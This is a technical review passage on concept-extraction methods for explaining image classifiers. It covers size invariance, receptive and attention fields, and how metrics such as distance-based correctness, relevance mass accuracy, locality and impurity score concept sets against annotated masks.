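*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) examines whether networks represent large and small versions of an object alike. It studies legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in photographs of people, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and Mask R-CNN, a network that detects and outlines objects. For each body part, Schwalbe trained a linear model to predict from one layer's activation map which pixels belong to that part. The model's weights form a concept vector.

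She estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between marked joints, and sorted the people into far, middle and close groups. Within each group, heights in the image differed by at most a factor of about two. A vector trained on one group generally located arms in that group no better than a vector trained on all sizes, and sometimes did worse. It should have done better if networks represented near and distant arms differently. In the layers that worked best, the vectors for single groups had cosine similarities above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes. The vectors for distant people differed most.

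Schwalbe concludes that the representations are mostly size-invariant, and this is the best evidence that ACE's assumption can hold. But the vectors for small and large arms could each have a similarity of about 0.7 with the vector for all sizes and still be at right angles to each other. For example, if the vector for all sizes is (1, 0), the one for small arms is (1, 1) and the one for large arms is (1, −1), both similarities are 0.71.

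A linear model can also give zero weight to activations that vary with size, as long as other activations in the layer reliably indicate an arm. K-means can't do this, because every difference in activations adds to the distance between two segments. ACE could therefore separate small arms from large ones, or put an enlarged arm in the wrong cluster, even if the network detects arms well at any size.

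The people in these photographs were also sharp and in their normal surroundings. The typical person in the close group was about 3.5 times as tall as the typical person in the far group, slightly less than the enlargement of ACE's coarsest segments. The experiment doesn't cover the ninefold enlargement of the finest segments.

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) presents what it calls tentative evidence for a mechanism of scale invariance. Many channels in the network's intermediate blocks responded to patterns regardless of scale, and removing them disproportionately impaired recognition of rescaled objects. If the other channels depend on scale, the effect of resizing would vary with the layer and with each channel's weight in the clustering.

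Blur from enlarging small images may also limit what the network detects. *A Practical Guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for Image Instance Retrieval* (2015) shrank photographs whose longer side was 640 pixels and used a VGG network's features to search for matching pictures. With features from the first fully connected layer, accuracy fell little until the photographs were smaller than a quarter of their original size, or 160 pixels, and then it fell quickly. If the network received every picture at its usual width of 224 pixels, the quick fall began when pictures had to be enlarged more than about 1.4 times. ACE's average enlargement is several times that. But finding a matching photograph requires finer detail than recognising a tyre, so recognising concepts may tolerate more enlargement.

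### An experiment that varies only the resizing

A clean test needs features of known size and a pipeline in which nothing else changes. It could use synthetic images of metal plates with round holes 10 or 30 pixels wide. One network would learn to reject plates with the larger holes, with every plate shown from the same distance. A second would learn to tell round holes from square ones on plates shown at many magnifications, so that hole size didn't help predict the class.

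The experimenter would cut a 90-pixel square around each hole and run it through the convolutional layers alone, which needs neither grey filling nor tiles. They would then enlarge the same squares threefold and ninefold and run them through again, keeping the layer, clustering and number of clusters the same. They would enlarge the random control patches by the same factor as the examples. Shrinking some squares to a third of their width and enlarging them back to 90 pixels would show how much of any change comes from blur alone.

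Enlarging an image threefold makes a 10-pixel hole 30 pixels wide, and we can compare the network's activations for the enlarged hole with those for real holes of both sizes. If they stay close to those for the original 10-pixel hole, resizing causes no problem for that network. If they match those for a real 30-pixel hole, the network has responded sensibly to a larger hole, but the method has turned a harmless hole into a defect. If they resemble neither, the enlarged input is unlike anything the network has learned.

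The second network should show the first outcome if varied training is enough to make resizing safe. In the first network, either of the other outcomes would justify avoiding enlargement, as SPACE does, but for different reasons. Repeating the test on an ImageNet classifier, with annotated objects photographed at several distances, would show whether ACE's ninefold enlargement changes what such a network detects.

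## Whether a layer's depth fixes a concept's size

ECLAD and NAVE combine layers from different depths because early layers should respond to small patterns and late layers to large ones. VCC uses larger segments at each later layer for the same reason. The expectation is well founded for CNNs. For example, a value in VGG-16's second pooling layer depends on a square only 16 pixels wide, so it can't respond to a whole wheel 100 pixels wide. A transformer's architecture imposes no such limit, so whether depth fixes a concept's size has to be answered separately for CNNs and transformers.

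### The receptive field of a small stack

The formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the final width in one step. Working forwards layer by layer gives the same result and shows where the growth comes from. Let *R<sub>l</sub>* be the width of the receptive field after layer *l*, and *J<sub>l</sub>* the number of pixels between neighbouring positions in that layer's map. Both start at 1, and each layer changes them as follows:

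$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,J_{l-1},\qquad J_l = J_{l-1}\,s_l$$

The first six layers of VGG-16 give these values:

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Receptive field | Pixels between positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

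The first convolution widens the receptive field by 2 pixels and the fourth widens it by 4, because the pooling layer between them doubles the spacing. After four pooling layers, each convolution adds 32 pixels.

Dilation, which leaves gaps between a filter's inputs, widens the receptive field without making the feature map coarser. A filter of width *k* with dilation *α* spans *α*(*k* − 1) + 1 positions, so a filter of width 3 with dilation 2 spans five positions.

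In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past some of the convolutions. A single layer therefore combines information from small and large areas of the image, and the receptive field size usually given for that layer describes only the largest area.

### Why the effective field is smaller

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the pixels that can affect a value from those that affect it noticeably, which it calls the effective receptive field. The paper measures this field by calculating how much the value changes when each pixel changes slightly.

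Counting paths explains the difference. Two layers of filters three values wide connect five pixels in a row to one output. The centre pixel has three paths to the output, its neighbours have two each, and the outermost pixels have one each. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. For *n* layers with a stride of one and equal weights, the full width and the standard deviation of the curve are

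$$R = n(k-1)+1,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With filters three values wide, six layers give a theoretical field 13 pixels wide, over which influence has a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Twenty-four layers give a field 49 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Quadrupling the layers thus nearly quadruples the width of the theoretical field but only doubles that of the effective one. In the deeper stack, a central square 17 pixels wide covers 12% of the theoretical field's area and accounts for about 93% of the influence.

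Strides make both fields grow faster. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the four pooling layers that ECLAD uses in VGG-16, assuming equal weights and average pooling. The last column lists a width of four standard deviations, which covers about 95% of the influence in each direction.

| Pooling layer | Theoretical field | Estimated effective field |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 16 pixels | 11 pixels |
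| Third | 44 pixels | 27 pixels |
| Fourth | 100 pixels | 55 pixels |
| Fifth | 212 pixels | 111 pixels |

In the deepest layer, the effective receptive field is little more than half as wide as the theoretical one. But it still doubles from each pooling layer to the next, so receptive fields still grow with depth, which ECLAD relies on.

A trained network's effective field can be much narrower than its theoretical field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and 150 afterwards. Two networks with identical layers can therefore use areas of different sizes, depending on what they have learned. *VisionHOPE* (2026) also shows a localised field in an early part of a ResNet-50, using maps averaged over 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

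Even knowing the exact effective receptive field wouldn't tell us a concept's size. The field limits how large a pattern one position can detect, but a position in a late layer may respond to something much smaller, such as a pinhole. The concept's size also depends on how many positions respond, and many do when a rough metal surface fills a photograph.

### Which blocks locate objects best

If late layers represented whole objects and earlier ones only their parts, adding earlier blocks to NAVE should change how well its concepts match objects. Boubekki and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO. They used VOC07 and VOC12, two collections of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects.

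For each photograph, Boubekki and colleagues drew a box around every segment and kept the one that best matched an annotated box. A match counted as correct if the overlap exceeded half of the two boxes' combined area. They acknowledge that using the annotations to choose the best segment raises the scores.

| Method | Clusters | VOC07 | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVE, last block | 5 | 59.7% | 62.2% |
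| NAVE, last two blocks | 5 | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| NAVE, last three blocks | 5 | 60.5% | 61.7% |
| CRAFT | 10 | 30.5% | 26.6% |
| CONE-SHAP | 10 | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| SLIC superpixels | – | 43.1% | 46.0% |

Using the last two blocks together did best on both collections. Adding a third block removed most or all of the gain, so more depths don't always help. The advantage of two blocks over one probably isn't due to a finer map, because this ResNet-50 uses dilation in its last block. Dilation usually replaces a stride, and if it does here, both blocks have maps of the same size.

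The differences between block choices are small compared with other sources of variation. Boubekki and colleagues report both 62.3% and 64.3% on VOC12 for what appears to be the same DINO-trained transformer with the same settings, so differences of one or two points may not be meaningful.

The number of clusters mattered more than the layer's depth. Using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, NAVE scored 53.2% on VOC07 with three clusters, 61.2% with five and 44.1% with seven. CRAFT and CONE-SHAP used ten clusters, which could split an object into pieces too small to match its box, so their low scores are weak evidence that NAVE's concepts are better.

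Another control used an untrained network, though this was a small transformer, ViT-S/16, rather than a ResNet-50. NAVE reached 45.2% on VOC07 with this network and five clusters, slightly more than SLIC. It reached 68.7% with the same transformer trained on ImageNet. Training improves the segments, but colour and position alone can find over 40% of the objects under this generous rule.

Using more depths also seems to help in a second test. Boubekki and colleagues used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and 20 clusters to segment photographs from COCO, a dataset whose objects and backgrounds are labelled. The share of correctly labelled pixels was 76.3% with the last block, 81.0% with the last two and 93.5% with the last three. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose even more, from 42.7% to 82.6%.

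However, each segment was given the label that fit it best, separately for each photograph. This favours small segments, since a segment that falls entirely within one object can always get the right label. If every pixel were its own segment, the score would be 100% whatever the network had learned. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the second block's map has 16 times as many positions as the fourth's, so adding the second block allows much smaller segments. When Boubekki and colleagues removed the per-photograph labelling, adding shallower blocks made the results worse.

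In the random-forest classification test on bird species, NAVE's accuracy was also higher with the last two blocks (66.0%) than with the last block alone (61.6%) or the last three (54.6%).

None of these tests separates results for small and large objects, so they can't show whether shallower blocks help specifically with small ones. For CNNs, the best-supported conclusion is that depth sets an upper limit on the size of the pattern that one position can detect, and that the area it actually uses tends to grow with depth. Depth sets no lower limit, and it doesn't determine how much of the image a concept covers. Stacking layers is a reasonable way to search for patterns of several sizes, but users still have to measure the extent of each concept they find.

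### Attention range in transformers

Each self-attention layer in a transformer has several heads, and each head mixes the tokens with its own weights. If patch *i* gives patch *j* the weight *a<sub>ij</sub>*, and their centres are *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*, the head's attention distance for patch *i* is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert$$

Suppose a patch's attention weights are 0.7 for itself, 0.2 for a neighbour 16 pixels away, and 0.1 for a patch 160 pixels away. Its mean attention distance is 0 + 3.2 + 16 = 19.2 pixels. The farthest patch contributes 16 of those pixels, although it receives only a tenth of the attention.

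*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) averaged each head's attention distance over 5,000 images. In large transformers trained on about 300 million images, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global ones. When the same architectures were trained only on ImageNet, their lowest layers didn't develop local attention, and they classified images much less accurately. Early layers in these transformers therefore attended to small neighbourhoods only with suitable training data, whereas a CNN's early layers do so by design.

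Patch tokens can stay local even in a layer with global attention. Skip connections carry each token's own content forward, and Raghu and colleagues found that in the final layer, tokens from the interior of the image were still most similar to their own patches. When they removed the class token and classified images from the average of all the patch tokens, the late tokens became much less local, and a single one could identify the image's class almost as well as all of them together. How much of the image a late patch token represents can therefore depend on how the classifier uses it.

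Recent measurements disagree about how attention range changes with depth. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that attention distance in CLIP increases from layer to layer, as expected from the methods that combine layers. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) reports a similar trend in the receptive fields of transformers with four to six layers, trained on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before birth. Before training, the fields were almost the same size in every layer, so the increase with depth came from training.

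Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest counterexample in *Growing to See*. They trained some transformers with 24 layers from the start and grew others from four layers to 24 by copying existing layers. The finished networks had identical architectures. With DINOv3, a newer relative of DINO, attention in the network that started with 24 layers was most local around layer 11 and then broadened. In the grown networks, the local phase came around layers 3 to 6.

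Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues grew a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct hidden patches, by repeatedly copying its last four layers. Attention in the resulting network alternated between global and local in a four-layer cycle, which persisted after ten times as much training. Choosing every fourth layer of this network could therefore yield several layers with similar attention ranges.

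Other measures of global processing also vary between networks. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) found that DINOv2's sensitivity to global structure peaked in intermediate layers and fell slightly in the last few. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) examines a signal that links patches of the same object and fades with distance. The signal's spatial pattern was clear in the first quarter of DINOv3's layers but only in the last third of DINOv2's. The comparison covered four layers per network, and the paper treats it as suggestive.

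### Two extents at the same depth

*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* shows more directly that vectors from the same depth can correspond to image areas of different sizes. With CLIP, LG-SAE takes patch tokens from the second-to-last layer and an image vector computed from the final class token, which are at almost the same depth. With DINOv2, it takes the class token and the patch tokens from the same layer. Each vector has 768 numbers, but a patch token corresponds to a square 14 pixels wide, while the class token corresponds to the whole photograph.

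Any difference in extent between the two sets of DINOv2 concepts must come from which token each concept describes and how many patches activate it, not from depth.

But the separation between the tokens isn't complete. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, examined background patches that attract unusually strong attention from the class token in a large version of DINOv2. By layer 15, about 40% of these patches' own attention went to the class token. Their vectors became abnormally long a few layers later.

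Ma and colleagues then blocked attention from patches to the class token in every layer. The average length of these vectors fell by 76%, which is good evidence that attention to the class token had helped cause the abnormality. A "local" concept found in a patch of empty sky may therefore partly describe the whole photograph.

The main objects may be less affected, since Boubekki and colleagues found that such abnormalities mostly disturbed NAVE's background segments. They also tested a small DINOv2 network with registers, which are extra tokens meant to hold global information that would otherwise end up in patches. It scored 66.5% for localisation on VOC07, compared with 66.0% without registers.

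In transformers, a layer's number is a poor guide to a concept's size unless that network has been measured, because training can move the local phase or repeat it. Whether the concept comes from patch tokens or the class token is more informative but not conclusive, since a patch token can carry global information and the class token can represent a small object. The area where a concept is active measures its extent more directly, and comparing that area with a ground-truth mask can show whether it matches the pattern in the image.

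## Scoring concept sets against annotated ground truth

In the tests of SPACE, people judged by eye whether a concept showed the right feature, and they could see which method had produced it. Ground-truth masks let a computer judge this by comparing two sets of pixels. But the masks are a fair standard only if they mark the patterns the network learned, and nobody knows those patterns for ordinary photographs. Posada-Moreno and colleagues therefore tested ECLAD mainly on artificial images, where they had chosen what separates the classes.

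Earlier tests with known answers, including one by Yeh, Kim and colleagues for their method ConceptSHAP, used labels for whether an attribute is present in an image. A concept scored well if its activation correlated with the label. But a high correlation doesn't show that the concept and the label refer to the same part of the image. For example, if birds always appeared against the sky, a concept for sky would score well on the label "bird".

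### Images with a known answer

Posada-Moreno and colleagues made six datasets of letters and symbols on textured or plain backgrounds.

| Dataset | First class | Second class | Irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A with a cork texture | Green B | Plus sign |
| ABplus | A with a foil texture | Green B | Several symbols |
| Big-Small | Blue B, 100 pixels high | Blue B, 40 pixels high | Plus sign |
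| CO | C | O with the same texture | Plus sign |
| colorGB | One blue letter | Only green letters | Extra green letter, plus sign |
| isA | A | Any letter from B to H | None |

Each dataset has 200 images per class, each 224 pixels square, with a mask for every shape and for the background. Irrelevant shapes are balanced between the classes, so they can't help a network classify. Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained five architectures on each dataset with 20 random seeds, for a total of 600 networks on the artificial images. They added two sets of industrial photographs with annotated defects.

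ECLAD was compared with ACE and ConceptSHAP. ConceptSHAP inserts a narrow extra layer into the network, trains it to preserve the network's accuracy, and treats each dimension of that layer as a concept. It scores the concepts with Shapley values.

The comparison requires a mask for every concept in every image, which ECLAD produces directly. For ACE, the researchers segmented each image and tested every segment for the concept. For ConceptSHAP, they stretched each dimension's map to the size of the image and used the average value as the cut-off.

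### Matching concepts to shapes

A common way to compare two masks is intersection over union (IoU), their overlap divided by their combined area. IoU is zero whenever the masks don't overlap, however close they are. This is a problem for the CO dataset, where a concept can mark the gap on the right of a C without touching the letter. IoU can also rise as masks move apart. When one copy of an O slides sideways over another, the overlap shrinks, then grows again at around 40 pixels, where the left side of one O meets the right side of the other.

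Posada-Moreno and colleagues instead add up how far each pixel of one mask lies from the nearest pixel of the other. They compute this with a distance transform, which gives every pixel its distance to a mask. If *P<sub>x</sub>* contains the shape's pixels in image *x*, *C<sub>x</sub>* contains the concept's pixels, and *E* is the set of images, the distance is

$$\mathrm{DST}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\Big(\sum_{a\in P_x}\min_{b\in C_x}\lVert a-b\rVert+\sum_{b\in C_x}\min_{a\in P_x}\lVert a-b\rVert\Big)$$

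Suppose the image is a single row of pixels, the shape covers pixels 1 to 4, and the concept covers pixels 3 to 7. Pixels 1 and 2 of the shape are 2 and 1 pixels from the concept, and pixels 5, 6 and 7 of the concept are 1, 2 and 3 pixels from the shape. The distance between the two masks is the sum of these, (2 + 1) + (1 + 2 + 3) = 9. Identical masks have a distance of zero.

The procedure matches each concept to the shape at the smallest distance from it. The concept is aligned if that shape distinguishes the classes and the distance is below a threshold. All other concepts are unaligned.

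A small patch of background rarely matches the background, because tens of thousands of background pixels lie far from the patch and their distances add up to a very large total. The patch instead matches a nearby letter, and only the threshold prevents it from counting as aligned. Posada-Moreno and colleagues don't give the threshold's value.

### Two kinds of correctness

Representation correctness (RC) measures whether aligned concepts are in the right place. Importance correctness (IC) measures whether the method gives them higher importance than unaligned concepts. If 𝒜 is the set of aligned concepts, 𝒰 the set of unaligned ones, and *I<sub>j</sub>* the importance of concept *j*, the two scores are

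$$\mathrm{RC}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{DST}_j$$

$$\mathrm{IC}=\frac{1}{\max_j|I_j|}\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}}|I_j|-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{U}}|I_j|\right)$$

The best possible RC is 0, and the best possible IC is 1. For ACE, *I<sub>j</sub>* is twice the TCAV score minus 1, so a meaningless TCAV score of 0.5 becomes zero.

Suppose a method returns five concepts. Two are aligned, with importance scores of 1.0 and 0.6, and three are unaligned, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0. The averages are 0.8 and 0.1, and the highest score is 1.0, so IC is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

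RC covers only aligned concepts, so missing a letter entirely does not lower it. IC depends on how many irrelevant concepts a method returns. If the method in the example also split the background into five more concepts with zero importance, the unaligned average would fall from 0.1 to about 0.04 and IC would rise to 0.76, even though the explanation would be no better.

### The A, the B and the plus sign

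Posada-Moreno and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a ResNet-34 trained on the AB dataset. A good concept set should include at least one of the letters as an important concept. If the plus sign appears in the set, its score should be near zero.

ECLAD found separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign little importance. ACE found the B and the plus sign but not the A, and several of its other concepts were patches of the same background. ConceptSHAP found the B twice but not the A or the plus sign. ACE and ConceptSHAP gave low scores to some aligned concepts and high scores to some unaligned ones.

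The results over all seeds were similar. ECLAD located shapes about as well as ACE and consistently better than ConceptSHAP. ACE did better when a shape had a clear border, like the green B or the defects in the leather photographs. ECLAD did better when the border was less clear, as with the cork-textured A, or when the relevant feature was only part of a letter, like the stroke that closes an O.

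ECLAD had the highest importance correctness for most combinations of dataset and network, according to Posada-Moreno and colleagues' detailed account, although they write in their summary that it did in all experiments. They attribute ACE's errors partly to TCAV, because a tiny but consistent effect can make a patch of background look important.

ECLAD's lead on importance is good evidence for its scoring, because the lead held across many networks. The comparison of locations is harder to interpret. ACE used 20 images per class, while ECLAD used up to 200. ConceptSHAP's masks came from only the last of ECLAD's four layers, so they were bound to be coarser. ACE also had an advantage, because its superpixels follow colour borders, which are very clean in artificial letters. A method that cuts along those borders can get a good RC even if the network represents the letter as a blurred area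 around it. ECLAD's halo around the B lowers its score, even though the halo may accurately show the network's activations.

### Larger shapes, larger penalties

The distance is a sum over pixels, so it depends on the size of the shape. Take a square 100 pixels wide and a concept mask of the same size, shifted 5 pixels to the right. In each row, five pixels of the square lie outside the mask, at distances of 1 to 5 pixels, which add up to 15. Five pixels of the mask lie outside the square at the same distances, so each row contributes 30 and the 100 rows give a distance of 3,000. For a square 40 pixels wide with the same shift, the distance is 1,200.

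By this measure, the mask for the small square is better. IoU gives the opposite ranking, with 0.90 for the large square and 0.78 for the small one, because a 5-pixel error matters more for a smaller shape. If both masks were off by a twentieth of the shape's width, the distances would be 3,000 for the large square and 240 for the small one.

Image resolution has the same effect. Doubling the image's width and height turns the first example into a 200-pixel square with a 10-pixel shift, and the distance rises from 3,000 to 22,000. For larger shifts, the factor approaches eight, because there are four times as many misplaced pixels and each is twice as far away. RC values from images of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a fixed threshold is stricter for large shapes than for small ones.

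When several methods find the same shapes in the same images, their ranking is less affected. But a method that finds both squares with a 5-pixel error has an average distance of 2,100, while one that misses the large square gets 1,200 and would therefore have the better RC.

Dividing each sum by the number of pixels in its mask would remove much of this dependence. This would give an average error in pixels, which could then be divided by the shape's width.

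In a later version of the procedure, *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) adapts ECLAD to networks that classify sensor recordings. It keeps the summed distance but sets the threshold at 20% of the maximum possible distance, so the threshold grows with the length of the recording. However, a long shape still builds up more distance than a short one, and both are compared with the same threshold unless the maximum is calculated separately for each shape.

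Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, replace the distance with relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of a concept's mask that falls inside the shape. If *u<sub>t</sub>* is the mask's value at time *t*, and *V* is the set of times that the shape covers,

$$\mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{t\in V}u_t}{\sum_{t}u_t}$$

RMA lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change with resolution. It still depends on the size of the shape, but large shapes are now easier, because a mask spread evenly over an image scores the share of the image that the shape covers. For a 224-pixel image, that is 20% for the 100-pixel square and 3% for the 40-pixel one. RMA also doesn't penalize a mask for missing part of the shape, so a mask that marks only a single point inside the shape gets a perfect score.

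### When the network learned something else

The masks show what the designers put into the images, which may differ from what the network uses. A network can separate A from B by checking only for a B. The right explanation would then give the B an importance of 1 and the A an importance of 0. If every irrelevant concept also scored 0, all the scores would be correct, but IC would be only 0.5.

This may have happened in the AB example. Posada-Moreno and colleagues name two of ECLAD's aligned concepts as important, the B and one other, but not the A. They trained each network until it converged, so it probably learned to separate the classes, but this doesn't show how. A more direct test would be to cover the A with background and check whether the prediction changes.

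In the ECLAD-ts paper, Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes are only a proxy for the ground truth. They point out that a network with *N* classes, each with its own shape, needs to recognise at least *N* − 1 of the shapes. With two classes, the network is therefore guaranteed to recognise only one shape.

*CENDRe* shows how this can affect a comparison. The method finds patterns in sensor recordings and marks the points in the signal that most influence a concept. Its authors tested it on noisy waves containing a square, a triangle or a rounded bump. They changed both correctness scores to avoid the threshold. If *A<sub>sk</sub>* is the average RMA of concept *k* for shape *s*, and there are *n* shapes, the new scores for a recording with one channel are

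$$\mathrm{sRC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_s\max_k A_{sk},\qquad \mathrm{sIC}=\frac{\sum_k I_k\,\max_s A_{sk}}{\sum_k I_k}$$

The first score uses the best concept for every shape, so a concept set that misses a shape now scores lower. The second is an average alignment that gives more weight to important concepts.

The methods ranked differently on the two scores. When one class contained a rounded bump and the other contained nothing, ECLAD-ts scored 0.82 for representation and CENDRe scored 0.73, averaged over 33 networks. When the classes were squares and bumps, ECLAD-ts scored 0.72 and CENDRe scored 0.60. CENDRe did better on importance across this family of datasets.

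Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks used only part of each shape, such as the corners of a square, and that CENDRe's masks reflected this while ECLAD-ts marked the whole square. That can't be the full explanation, because RMA doesn't penalise a mask for covering only part of a shape, so some of CENDRe's mask must also have fallen outside the shape. Their other explanation seems stronger. They ran ECLAD-ts with between 2 and 10 concepts and reported the run with the best representation score, whereas CENDRe set the number automatically.

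The new importance score, sIC, also has a weakness, because it can be high even when a method has scored the background wrongly. A network may recognise a class by the absence of a square, so Holzapfel and colleagues treat "no square here" as an additional shape, covering everything outside the square. If a method gave all its importance to a concept that covered only background, that concept would align perfectly with "no square here", and sIC would be 1 whether or not the network used the absence of a square.

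### Parts and regions in photographs

Sparse autoencoders trained on millions of photographs have thousands of concepts, too many to test with a few artificial letters. *CFM* therefore scores concepts against human annotations in two collections of real photographs, PartImageNet and COCO-Stuff, the second of which outlines objects and background materials such as grass. Wittenmayer and colleagues adapted three measures from earlier work for this scoring.

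The scoring method first stretches a concept's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the strongest pixels that together hold 90% of the activation. It also slightly widens the outlines drawn by human annotators, then compares the two areas using intersection over union (IoU).

Locality measures whether any concept fits a labelled region in a given image. If *L* is the set of labels, and *X<sub>l</sub>* contains the images with label *l*,

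$$\text{Locality}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{1}{|X_l|}\sum_{x\in X_l}\max_c\mathrm{IoU}_{c,l}(x)$$

Consistency requires one concept to fit the label across images. *X<sub>l</sub><sup>c</sup>* contains every image in which the label or the concept appears, so a concept that is active without the label gets a zero for that image:

$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\max_c\frac{1}{|X_l^c|}\sum_{x\in X_l^c}\mathrm{IoU}_{c,l}(x)$$

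Suppose two photographs show a wing. One concept has an IoU of 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while another has 0.2 and 0.5. Locality averages the best IoU in each photograph, which gives (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. Consistency uses the same concept for both photographs, so it is 0.35, the average IoU of either concept.

Impurity measures how a concept's activation is divided among the labels. If a share *q<sub>l</sub>* falls inside label *l*, the impurity in that image is

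$$H=-\sum_l q_l\log q_l$$

The final score averages this entropy over images and concepts. With natural logarithms, a concept with all its activation in one label scores 0, a 90/10 split between two labels scores 0.33, and an even split scores 0.69. Unlabelled background counts as a label here, but not in the other two measures.

The table compares *CFM* with PatchSAE, an earlier sparse autoencoder for CLIP's patch tokens, and with LG-CBM, the concept bottleneck model from *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*. Impurity is the only measure for which lower is better.

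| Measure and dataset | PatchSAE | CFM | LG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality, PartImageNet | 32.2% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Locality, COCO-Stuff | 34.6% | 44.5% | 50.7% |
| Consistency, PartImageNet | 13.1% | 15.3% | 21.8% |
| Consistency, COCO-Stuff | 12.7% | 13.1% | 21.1% |
| Impurity, PartImageNet | 0.353 | 0.333 | 0.206 |
| Impurity, COCO-Stuff | 0.663 | 0.539 | 0.406 |

LG-CBM did best on every measure. Its scores are averages over three training runs, which differed from each other far less than LG-CBM differed from CFM. The two methods' patch dictionaries are the same size, so neither had more candidates to choose from. CFM's results also suggest that the number of candidates matters little, since increasing its dictionary from about 4,000 to 16,000 concepts raised locality by less than one point.

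The training data could explain part of LG-CBM's lead. Benou and Riklin Raviv trained their autoencoder on ImageNet, the source of PartImageNet's photographs, whereas CFM learned from captioned images on the web. However, LG-CBM's lead was just as clear on COCO-Stuff, which doesn't come from ImageNet.

Consistency is low for all three methods, even though locality is fairly high. A well-fitting concept often exists for a part in one photograph, but no single concept fits that part well across photographs. Several narrower concepts might each cover some instances of the part, such as one for duck wings and another for parrot wings. Each could be meaningful and still get a low consistency score, because the annotators used one label for both.

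*CFM* also includes the C²-score, which needs no annotations. It uses DINOv2 features to measure whether a concept highlights similar content across images. CFM scored 0.465 and PatchSAE 0.295. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CFM's smoothing relies on DINO, an earlier network in the same family, so the method and the score partly share a measure of similarity.

### Small parts and large objects in the scores

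Locality and consistency put small patterns at a disadvantage because CFM's activation map has only 14 by 14 positions. If a concept is active at exactly one position, stretching the map to 224 by 224 pixels spreads the activation towards the neighbouring positions. It then takes about 590 pixels to hold 90% of the total activation, roughly the area of a 24-by-24-pixel square.

The pinhole from the casting photographs would be about 7 pixels wide at this resolution, or 9 with the widened outline. Even if a concept found every pinhole and nothing else, its IoU would be at most 81/590, or 14%. A concept for an object 100 pixels wide would still score about 86% if its mask extended 5 pixels too far on every side. A low score for a small part may therefore reflect the coarse grid rather than a bad concept.

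Impurity has the opposite bias. A concept for a few feathers can lie entirely within the label "wing" and score 0. A concept for the whole bird that is spread evenly over the head, body, wing and tail scores 1.39, although "bird" is a good concept. A concept that appears only in unlabelled background also scores 0, whatever it shows.

The main comparisons in both papers average over all labels, so they don't show whether a method is better at finding small parts or large objects. Researchers could use the existing masks to group the labels by area, then report locality for each group next to the highest score the grid allows for regions of that size.

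Posada-Moreno and colleagues' Big-Small dataset is an even more direct test, because its classes differ only in size. But they chose AB, CO and the leather photographs to represent their combined results, so their comparison doesn't show how ECLAD, ACE and ConceptSHAP performed on the one dataset they designed to test scale.

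## Testing importance, completeness and human understanding

A mask can show that a concept matches something people have outlined, but nobody has a list of the concepts that a network has learned from ordinary photographs. Researchers therefore test concept sets indirectly. They remove concepts and see whether the predictions change, measure how much of the network's accuracy the concepts can account for, and ask people what the concepts mean. A set can pass one of these tests and fail another, since people may recognise a concept that the network doesn't use.

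### Adding and deleting concepts

Researchers track the network's accuracy as they delete concepts from a photograph, starting with the most important, or insert them into a blank image. Ghorbani and colleagues adapted these deletion and insertion tests from Dabkowski and Gal's pixel tests.

They segmented 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs as ACE does and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. When the network saw only the segments from the five most important concepts, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. For example, a network that classified 75% of the complete photographs correctly would classify about 60% correctly from those segments alone. Removing the five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

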